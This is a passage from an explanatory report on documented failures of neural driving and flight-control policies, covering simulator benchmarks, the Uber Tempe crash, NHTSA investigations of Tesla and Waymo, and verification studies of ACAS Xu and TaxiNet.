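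The neural policy crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulations in which the car in front made an emergency stop and its own car had the weakest braking. Every run began from a position in which braking could prevent a crash.

The researchers repeated the test with two kinds of guard based on the proven rule. One replaced any unsafe command with braking, and the other chose the network's most preferred command among the safe ones. Neither version crashed in any of the 1,000 runs, and the average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47. However, the proof covers the mathematical model, which the simulator didn't always match. Cars in highway-env sometimes went faster or slower than the model allows. Those speeds would have switched off the second guard if the researchers had not widened its speed limits.

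Better training produced a network that passed random tests but could still crash. In this second network's training, cars braked suddenly much more often, and most runs started from positions where a crash was avoidable. It had no crashes in 1,000 random tests with emergency stops. However, NCubeV found 11,059 counterexample regions, and simulations started from example inputs in these regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops.

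These higher counts don't mean that the second network was worse, because the check covered up to five cars instead of two, and the number of regions is a poor guide to how often a car would enter them. The counts also show how much 1,000 runs without a crash can miss. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a crash rate as high as 0.3%, and this limit applies only to starting positions like those in the test.

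A few of the crashes came from errors in the simulator. In 181 of the normal-traffic cases and 40 of the emergency stops, the car crashed even if it braked immediately, which the proof rules out. The simulator calculates movement in short steps, and these crashes disappeared when the researchers shortened the steps. Almost all the crashes caused by the network's commands remained.

### Success rates and infractions on Bench2Drive

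Bench2Drive tests the whole driving task on 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. According to *BLUE* (2026), the routes contain 44 kinds of scenario, which test merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. A route counts as a success only if the car reaches its destination in time without a traffic violation. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that driving slowly doesn't reduce the driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for violations. A separate efficiency score measures speed.

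Several recent models that combine language with driving fail about half of these routes. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) lists six with success rates between 40% and 58%. AutoVLA has the highest rate, but in LaWanle a version of it passed at most 42% of the turns in any simulator.

*TrajWAM* (2026) reports a higher success rate for a model of the same name with about 4 billion parameters. The model succeeded on 166 of 220 routes (75%, 95% interval 69% to 81%). On the 54 failed routes, the most frequent problems were leaving the planned route (21 routes), hitting another vehicle (13) and running out of time (12), and some routes had more than one problem.

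On 24 of the failed routes, the car did reach its destination but broke a rule on the way:

| Infraction | Routes |
|---|---|
| Left the planned route | 9 |
| Hit another vehicle | 8 |
| Drove outside the lanes of the route | 5 |
| Ran a red light | 1 |
| Hit a fixed object | 1 |

The model collided on at least 13 routes, or about 6% of the total. These collisions are its clearest safety violations. Leaving the planned route is not necessarily dangerous, and a car that runs out of time may have been standing still, but a success rate alone counts these failures the same as a collision. The routes are built around difficult situations, so the 6% is not a crash rate for ordinary traffic.

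Neural policies do worse in tests that focus on emergencies. Gao and colleagues cite one that recreates the collision tests of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, in which the car meets a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle. Two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, crashed in 89% and 93% of runs. In another test with 28 kinds of event, the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases, while a planner with hand-written rules succeeded in 81%. The simpler planner's higher success rate suggests that many of the learned policies' failures were avoidable.

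Gao and colleagues excluded CARLA because its images come from a game engine and it has relatively few scripted scenes, so a policy can adapt to the simulator without learning to drive well elsewhere. *BLUE* also used Fail2Drive, a newer CARLA benchmark that tests for this by pairing 100 standard routes with 100 rare and difficult ones.

### From simulators to real cars

A policy's results often don't carry over from one simulator to another, so they are uncertain evidence about a real car. In LaWanle, five models passed an average of 64% of turns in the simulator that their developers had trained on or used to report results, and 36% in the other two simulators. WA-JEPA passed 68% of the turns on HUGSIM and 9% on AlpaSim, although both simulators reconstruct real streets. Alpamayo 1.5 did much better on AlpaSim than on HUGSIM, so the differences can't be due only to some turns being harder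 than others.

The types of failure may carry over from simulators to real roads better than the failure rates do. The lane-keeping systems in OpenLKA drifted most in tight bends, and several of the models in LaWanle drove well on straight roads but failed many turns. Two others, UniAD and AutoVLA, had trouble even on straight roads. The similarity is loose, because the systems in OpenLKA were commercial products whose controllers may not have been neural policies, and nobody drove them through the same bends in a simulator.

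Neural policies have been tested in real cars, but only on a small scale. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four general-purpose AI models each had up to three attempts to drive a Toyota Corolla slowly around a course of cones in a parking lot. The models received camera images and commanded the steering and speed. Unlike in the CARLA tests that pause for the policy, the car could keep moving while a model worked out its next command, so slow answers affected the driving. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past the halfway point.

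These models were not trained specifically to drive, so we can infer little from their failures about Dave-2 or the models on Bench2Drive. The course also had no simulated version for comparison. To measure how well a simulator predicts failures, researchers would have to drive the same policy through the same manoeuvres in the simulator and in a real car, then count how many failures match. None of the studies above did this, so their failure rates apply to simulated cars.

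## What has gone wrong with learned driving systems on public roads?

After a crash on a public road, nobody can repeat the drive with one input changed, and often only the manufacturer has the complete data. US investigators did, however, publish a second-by-second reconstruction of a fatal crash in 2018.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's automated driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before impact.

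Uber's design was modular. Radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected objects around the car. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", predicted its path from its class and earlier positions, and planned the car's path around it.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
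| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

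The third column shows the perception error. The system detected the woman for 5.6 seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian. This error alone need not have been fatal, because the sensors kept measuring her position, and the measurements showed her crossing the road.

The software was designed to discard an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed, so the woman repeatedly became a new object with no known movement. It also treated every object classed as "other" as stationary. If an object in a traffic lane stayed classed as a vehicle or bicycle for a moment, the software assumed it would continue along that lane. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the design did not account for jaywalkers. Even if the system had classified her correctly, it could have predicted her crossing only from her measured speed, after recognising her as a pedestrian several times in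 a row.

A separate set of rules governed emergency braking. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second, which Uber called action suppression. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators it had feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits. In that case, the system was designed to slow the car gently and sound a warning, without braking hard to soften the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

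The delay probably wasn't decisive, though it is the most notorious part of this design. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the woman when the delay began. Uber's limits made the braking force build up over 1.4 seconds, so braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to roughly 30 to 35 mph. Predicting her path correctly would have mattered much more, because the car could still have stopped within the same limits until about 2.2 seconds before impact, and by then the system had been detecting her for more than three seconds.

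Two other safeguards were missing. Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds to about one second before the crash. The NTSB found that Uber rarely checked on its operators and had stopped putting a second operator in each car.

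Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when it can't prevent a collision. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version. According to NTSB, Uber reported that this version would have recognised a pedestrian from 88 m away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber did this simulation itself. The new version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show which change would have saved her.

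The *Vehicle Automation Report* describes what the classifier did but doesn't state whether it was a neural network. It probably was, since neural networks were already the usual way to recognise objects in 2018. But a planner that followed explicit rules issued the commands, so the crash is at most a case of conventional code failing to contain a learned component's error. The crash violated any specification that forbids preventable collisions, because the car had enough time and braking power to stop.

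### Tesla's two systems

Tesla has sold two driver-assistance systems, and reports of crashes often confuse them. Autopilot, the older and simpler one, mainly keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving, or FSD, also makes turns and responds to traffic lights. It is now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) because the driver has to watch the road at all times and remains responsible for the driving.

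Tesla said in its release notes for FSD version 12 that a single end-to-end neural network had replaced most of the hand-written code for driving on city streets. Version 12 reached ordinary customers in early 2024. If Tesla's claim is accurate, FSD has since been a neural control policy in the full sense on those streets. The claim doesn't cover Autopilot, earlier versions of FSD, or highway driving in the first releases of version 12. To answer the first attribution question about a crash, an investigator therefore needs to know which system and version was running and what kind of road the car was on.

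The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, has opened several investigations. The table shows what each one covered when it began.

| Opened | System | Vehicles | Subject | Initial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Autopilot | 765,000 | Crashes into stopped emergency vehicles | 11 crashes |
| October 2024 | FSD | 2.4 million | Warnings in poor visibility | 4 crashes |
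| October 2025 | FSD | 2.9 million | Traffic violations | 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes |
| October 2026 | Robotaxi | 1,000 | Speeding in school zones | A petition with 3 videos, no crashes |

The Autopilot investigation led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the stated defect was that Autopilot's controls did too little to prevent misuse. The recall therefore concerned driver supervision, not the steering commands. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but released a software update with more prominent alerts. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update was adequate, after finding crashes in cars that already had it.

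The last row of the table is only an allegation so far. NHTSA has agreed to evaluate the petition before deciding whether to grant it (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

### Poor visibility

Tesla's FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. This software matters because a driving network doesn't reject a bad image by itself.

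NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 2026) lists nine crashes involving Tesla's FSD software, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions such as glare or warned the driver only immediately before impact. The agency found more crashes of the same kind in Tesla's answers to its questions, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

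The driving software failed to respond to a vehicle, and separately, the monitoring software failed to detect in time that the cameras were impaired. Either error could come from a neural network, but NHTSA doesn't say how Tesla built either system. The monitoring error removed the driver as a safeguard, at least for drivers who were relying on the warning. A warning one second before the crash is too late if a driver needs 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard, the figure Sato and colleagues used in their road-patch study.

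The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before the general release of version 12, so it can't simply count as a failure of Tesla's end-to-end network. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an improved detector the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA has moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, covering an estimated 3.2 million cars. It is concerned that the updated detector also fails to warn drivers properly, and plans to analyse six more recent incidents. The agency has not yet concluded that the cars have a defect.

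### Red lights and opposing lanes

The traffic-law investigation bears more directly on neural policies because it concerns the manoeuvres themselves. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 23 injuries and no deaths. In six, a car with FSD engaged ran a red light at a junction and was then in a collision. In others, cars entered oncoming lanes or tried to turn the wrong way into a road despite the signs. Most of the 58 are complaints from the public that the agency had not yet verified.

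Some of the cars stopped completely at the red light before driving on. This suggests FSD detected the light at first, but it doesn't explain why the cars then moved. For example, the network may have applied another lane's green light to the car's own lane, or it may have identified the red light correctly but still made the car go.

Several incidents took place at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The cause could be a network that misreads unusually placed traffic lights or conventional code that uses a wrong map, since either would repeat its mistake there. Tesla has since taken action at this junction, but the public documents don't describe what it did. If it corrected a map, any perception error would remain at similar junctions elsewhere.

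The supervising driver makes it harder to say which specification a car broke. Under US rules, the driver must obey traffic law even when FSD is steering. NHTSA therefore focuses on whether FSD acts too unexpectedly for the driver to intervene. A driver has time to brake if the car rolls slowly towards a red light, but may not have time to stop a sudden lane change into oncoming traffic. Blaming the driver for that lane change would mean that the supervision requirement excuses any command the software issues.

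By December 2025, NHTSA had received 62 complaints and identified 14 crash reports and four media reports. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must include how the system classified the traffic signal, whether that classification agreed with the map, the car's next planned action and what the driver did. These are almost exactly the facts needed to decide whether a perception error, a planning error or a person caused the violation.

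### Was the system engaged?

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported in November 2026 on federal filings about the crashes, which happened in the United States. The phrase "Autopilot or FSD" leaves open whether a hand-coded system or an end-to-end network was in use. A report that a system was engaged also doesn't establish that it caused the crash.

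Sometimes it is unclear whether the driving system was engaged during a crash. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past cones and flares into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring both officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not independently confirmed his account, and the police had not released the software version. The driver has a motive to blame the car, but investigators could use its data logs to check whether FSD was engaged.

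If he was asleep, the system that checks the driver's attention failed too. Tesla's main monitor is a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. The crash happened just before midnight, and according to the owner's manual, this monitoring doesn't work in poor light or if the driver wears sunglasses or a hat that hides the eyes.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver to share the blame for failures. The company has repeatedly recalled the cars for particular kinds of behaviour. In these recalls, Waymo usually changes the software or restricts where the cars may drive.

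The first problem was that Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses. In most of the United States, drivers have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in one of the Austin cases, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo told NHTSA that it had installed a fix on every affected car by 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall in December.

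On 6 November 2026, the agency opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that the NTSB is conducting its own investigation.

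The fact that a majority of the incidents came after the fix doesn't show whether they became less frequent. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total is hidden from the public. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the three months before the fix and 60 in the nine months after it. Most would have happened after the fix, but the monthly rate would have halved. The rate per mile would have fallen further if the fleet was also growing. Still, the fix was supposed to be complete, and any violation by a car that had it means the behaviour was still possible.

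Another recall in 2026 concerned flooded roads. In April, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of road in San Antonio, Texas. According to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), from the news aggregator Head Topics, the system detected that the water might be too deep, and the car slowed down but didn't stop. If so, perception was good enough and the decision was wrong, whereas the Uber crash began with a perception failure. Waymo removed roads with a high flood risk from its service area while it worked on a technical fix.

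Waymo cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes during two periods of the same year. Head Topics reports that they entered closed construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks in the spring, despite new restrictions on freeway driving, and that this led to a recall of more than 3,000 cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. Around the same time, one car drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways, calling the incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company soon ended freeway trips nationwide.

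The resulting recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. The other recall reported on 30 November covers the same number and was issued because cars failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to by hand.

We know even less about the software behind these incidents than about Tesla's. The published accounts describe the school-bus defect as a software issue, which could mean a fault in a neural network or in a few lines of conventional code. Waymo's cars certainly contain learned components, but none of these accounts identifies one as the source of a wrong command.

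In at least one case, a human error may have caused the violation. Waymo employs remote agents who answer queries its cars send when the software cannot determine what to do. Head Topics describes a car that stopped behind a school bus in January 2026 and drove on after an agent mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. The software's first decision, to stop, was correct, so the violation was not a failure of a neural policy.

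### Why a repaired behaviour can return

A fix may cover only the situations engineers know about. A car can approach a school bus from behind, from the opposite direction or around a corner, and other traffic may hide the stop sign on its side. If a network makes the decision, adding some of these scenes to its training data doesn't guarantee the right command in the others. Gleave and colleagues' retrained policies similarly lost to new adversaries.

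The next update can also undo a repair. Retraining a network changes many of its parameters at once, so it might improve the response to floods but worsen the response to buses. In Codevilla and colleagues' tests, changing only the random seed changed how a policy failed. Developers can test every new version on all the old failures, but this only helps with situations similar to those in the tests.

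Restricting where the cars drive is more reliable in the short term, since a car kept off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. But this doesn't change the driving software, so the behaviour can return as soon as the company lifts the restriction. The company also has to know where the hazard will be, which is harder for floods than for freeways because floods can reach roads that nobody marked as high-risk.

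No public evidence shows which of these explanations applies to Waymo. NHTSA's school-bus query is supposed to identify the causes of the later incidents, and remote agents may be one cause.

### Crash rates per mile

A large fleet will have more incidents than an equally safe small one, so the number of incidents alone doesn't measure how dangerous a system is. The usual solution is to divide crashes by miles driven and compare the result with the rate for human drivers.

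Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers mentions in his article on the recalls. If that's roughly right, the benefit is very large and would outweigh a few dozen traffic violations. But Waymo calculated the figure itself, and a percentage is hard to evaluate without the number of crashes behind it. For example, if human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars had one, the reduction would be 95%. But with only one crash, by the usual statistics for rare events, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72% to more than 99%.

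A fair comparison between robotaxis and human drivers also requires similar streets, weather and times of day. Robotaxis drive only in areas that their operator has selected, so comparing them with all American drivers could make them look safer or more dangerous than they are, depending on the roads. A definition of a crash that includes minor collisions can also distort the result, because people often don't report these, while an automated car records them. This is less of a problem for serious crashes, since few go unreported.

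A low crash rate is also weak evidence about violations that rarely lead to a crash. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in a register of robot incidents, notes that Waymo's school-bus recall filing reported no collisions, and the closed-lane incidents caused none either. Waymo's cars could therefore be much safer than human drivers overall and still be worse at stopping for school buses. Finding out would require comparing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers pass a stopped school bus, per bus encountered.

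The main difficulty in judging Tesla's software is that a driver supervises it, so the crash rate with FSD engaged measures the two together. If drivers catch 99 of every 100 dangerous commands, the software alone would crash 100 times as often as the statistics suggest. We also don't know how many miles the 58 incidents came from. The 2.9 million cars in the investigation are those equipped with FSD, and some owners may hardly use it. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked for the miles driven with FSD engaged and not engaged, which would allow a comparison between the two, though it could mislead if people mostly turn FSD on for easy roads.

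Crash totals also include crashes that the automated car didn't cause. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves before the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the Uber car. The Uber car was the striking vehicle in only two, and in one of those the operator had already taken over.

### What the public records leave out

Most US data on these crashes comes from a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes to NHTSA. The reports depend on what each company detects and how quickly it files. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) began examining why Tesla had submitted some reports late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In the visibility investigation, Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged.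 NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

Even Tesla has to work to find the relevant incidents in its own records. When NHTSA asked for everything related to traffic violations, Tesla ran a keyword search that returned many irrelevant results. In January 2026 it asked for more time, saying that 8,313 records still needed manual review, and NHTSA (2026) granted the request.

The public then sees only part of what the regulator receives. A company can claim that information is confidential for business reasons, and it then submits a second version with those passages removed. The rules are reasonable, since competitors could learn a lot from a detailed description of a driving system. But outsiders would need the same details, such as how the system perceives a traffic light and plans its response, to attribute a crash to a network. If only the software version were removed, the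 public could not tell whether a Tesla crashed while running the end-to-end network or the older code.

Full disclosure wouldn't always settle the question either. The log of a modular system such as Uber's contains each object's class and predicted path, so the NTSB could see where the error arose and which rules made it worse. The log of an end-to-end network may show only the camera images and the steering command. To find out why the network produced that command, investigators would need the network itself, so they could rerun it on altered images and see which alterations change the command.

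## What unsafe behaviour is documented in aircraft, drones and spacecraft?

In aviation, most documented failures of neural policies happened to research prototypes in simulation. In some simulated runs, a collision-avoidance network turns an aircraft into another's path, and in others a taxiing aircraft leaves the runway. Neural policies have also flown real aircraft with a safety pilot on board, but public accounts of those flights describe few failures. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were not failures of neural policies, because the software involved contained no neural network, although a source cited by Shi and colleagues blames the crashes on AI.

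### Replacing the ACAS Xu table

All large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is a newer system, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. For each combination of inputs, a program calculates in advance which advisory best balances the risk of a collision against the nuisance of an unnecessary alert. In flight, the computer only has to look up the advisory.

A table like this grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose it covers 20 values each of the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction, its relative heading and each aircraft's speed. That makes 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations. Repeating them for every pairing of five previous advisories with nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation gives 144 million entries. If each entry holds a four-byte score for each of the five possible advisories,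 the table takes up 2.9 gigabytes. The real table is similar in size, at over two gigabytes.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the 45 networks that researchers trained to replace the ACAS Xu lookup table. Each network covers one combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, so it needs only the other five inputs. It has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has only about 13,300 parameters, so all 45 together take up little memory.

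The training resembles imitation learning with the table as the expert. However, the network also produces outputs for situations between the table's entries. Katz and colleagues note that this sometimes makes it better than the table, but it can also produce an unintended advisory.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored some of this work, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). The networks were research prototypes, and none of the failures described here happened on an aircraft in service.

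### What Reluplex proved

Engineers had tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to check whole ranges of inputs instead. Each neuron in these networks either passes on a positive input (active) or outputs zero (inactive). With 300 neurons, a naive check might have to consider 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Reluplex fixes a neuron as active or inactive only when it has to, and fixing about a tenth of them was often enough to settle the rest.

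They tested ten properties. The table shows seven of them, and Reluplex proved the other three for one network each.

| Required behaviour | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Refuted for 35, proved for 1 |
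| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted |

The researchers later judged the behaviour behind the 35 refutations in the second row to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may advise continuing to turn even when the intruder is far away. The property was stricter than it needed to be. The refutation in the last row exposed a real error. The network's output differed from the table it was supposed to imitate, as simulations had already suggested, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address the error.

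Each of these properties concerns a single advisory. One of them guarantees a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, but not that the turn is in the right direction or that the next 50 advisories keep the aircraft apart.

### A turn into another aircraft's path

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the closed loop by working backwards from near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart. They divided all such states into about 1.3 million small groups. For each group, their program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks there to see whether they would have issued the advisory that led to the near-collision. It then repeated this for each earlier second. If it reached a state in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical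 miles) apart, where the system is not yet active, it had found a complete run from a normal start to a near-collision.

To limit the number of cases, the program rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each suspicious run with the original networks and unrounded inputs. They usually found a real failure in under a minute.

The conditions also made the task easy for the networks. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flew in a straight line at constant speed. Sensor noise and slow pilot responses therefore can't explain a failure under these conditions.

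In one run, the aircraft the system controls flies at 114 feet per second, or about 68 knots. The intruder is behind it and to its left, at the same altitude, flying at 1,100 feet per second, close to the speed of sound.

| Time (s) | Distance (ft) | Advisory | Total turn so far (degrees right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61,462 | Clear of conflict | 0 |
| 7 | 54,540 | Weak right | 0 |
| 17 | 44,683 | Weak right | 15 |
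| 39 | 22,887 | Weak right | 48 |
| 54 | 7,604 | Strong right | 70.5 |
| 58 | 3,418 | Weak right | 82.5 |
| 60 | 1,299 | Strong right | 85.5 |
| 61 | 254 | Strong right | 88.5 |

The starting positions and speeds imply that, if neither aircraft had turned, the intruder would have crossed behind the slower aircraft and passed it on the right, about 4,260 feet away, which is more than eight times the limit. The first weak right turn leads away from the intruder, which is still on the left, but into its path, because it is crossing to the right. About 17 seconds into the run, the intruder is directly behind, and any further right turn is towards it. The networks keep advising right turns for the remaining 44 seconds.

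Bak and Tran point out that the usual way of evaluating collision avoidance systems can hide collisions that the system itself causes. It compares the number of near-collisions in a large set of simulated encounters with and without the system, so a system that prevents 100 collisions and causes five gets a good score.

In a second run, the networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft flew too slowly to get out of the way. Preventing that failure might require a longer range rather than better advisories. A third run, which lasted 159 seconds, probably failed because the system can represent the direction of an intruder directly behind as either 180 or −180 degrees. When the intruder crossed from one side to the other, the input jumped by 360 degrees although the intruder's real position hardly changed, and the advisory switched from weak left to strong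 right a few seconds before the near-collision.

These failures are rare in random tests. When Bak and Tran simulated encounters at the same altitude, with conditions drawn evenly from the whole operating range, about one in 88,000 ended in a near-collision. With a changing vertical separation, the rate was about one in 21 million. Most of the near-collisions involved a slow aircraft and a very fast intruder. Real traffic has a different mix of speeds, so neither rate is an estimate of the risk in service.

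Speed also determines what can be proved. With the controlled aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the program found no path to a near-collision in 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, it found a run that ended with the aircraft 498.5 feet apart, 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot zone. The proof for the faster range applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs, and it checks the distance only once a second. Two aircraft flying toward each other at these speeds can close by more than 2,000 feet in that time, enough to pass through the zone between two checks. Bak and Tran say that the method could be extended to cover the time between checks.

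### TaxiNet and the runway centreline

TaxiNet is an experimental system that Boeing developed to steer an aircraft along a runway using a camera on its right wing. A neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off, and a hand-written controller turns the estimates into a steering angle. The network therefore isn't a neural policy in the strict sense. But the controller has no way to notice a bad estimate. In the version that *SAVER* (2024) tested, the whole controller is one formula:

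steering angle = −0.74 × estimated offset − 0.44 × estimated heading error

If the network always estimates the offset 1 m too far to the right, the formula holds the aircraft where the estimate is zero, which is 1 m left of the centreline.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Because many test runs started up to 8 m away and at an angle of up to 30 degrees, the researchers instead required the aircraft to come within 1.5 m in the first ten seconds and stay there until the end of the 30-second run. They varied the starting position, time of day, clouds and rain, and made sure that a correctly steered aircraft could always meet the relaxed requirement.

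TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and the aircraft left the runway entirely in 9.1%. The researchers repeated the failed runs, giving the controller the true offset and heading instead of the network's estimates. The controller then met the requirement every time, so the network's errors had caused all the failures.

Several conditions made these errors more likely. TaxiNet consistently did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway around 1,350 to 1,500 m from the start, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines. On clear afternoons, its performance varied from hour to hour, even though the view of the runway was bright and sharp. The aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

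They then trained new versions on the same number of images as the original, chosen in different ways.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of all test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of all test conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Training the same kind of network on images with better coverage removed its dependence on time of day and clouds. With a version trained on extra images from the intersection, the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there, and that version did worse on the rest of the runway than the two trained on general samples.

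Adding known failures to an existing dataset could also lower the success rate. The researchers continued training the second version in the table with 20% more images. The success rate rose from 82% to 85% when the extra images came from all conditions, but fell to 73% when they came from the intersection. Adding examples of each failure to fix it may therefore create other failures.

Fremont and colleagues say that even the best version's 14% failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system. They describe TaxiNet as a simple prototype that was never intended for deployment. The tests used deliberately difficult starting conditions, so an aircraft that starts on the centreline at noon would probably fail less often.

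*SAVER* instead added random noise to every pixel of the reduced camera image. The aircraft started 5 m off the centreline and taxied for 100 m. It couldn't get back to within 1 m of the centreline with a probability of at least 90%.

### The gap between the dashes

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained their own, much smaller network for a similar task. They shrank each camera image to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels and built the steering formula into the network's last layer. The network is fully a neural policy because it turns the image directly into a rudder command, once a second.

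It did well in ordinary tests. The researchers ran 400 simulations in different weather, with the aircraft starting up to 5 m from the centreline. After 20 seconds the aircraft was never more than about 1 m off, and its heading was always within 2 degrees.

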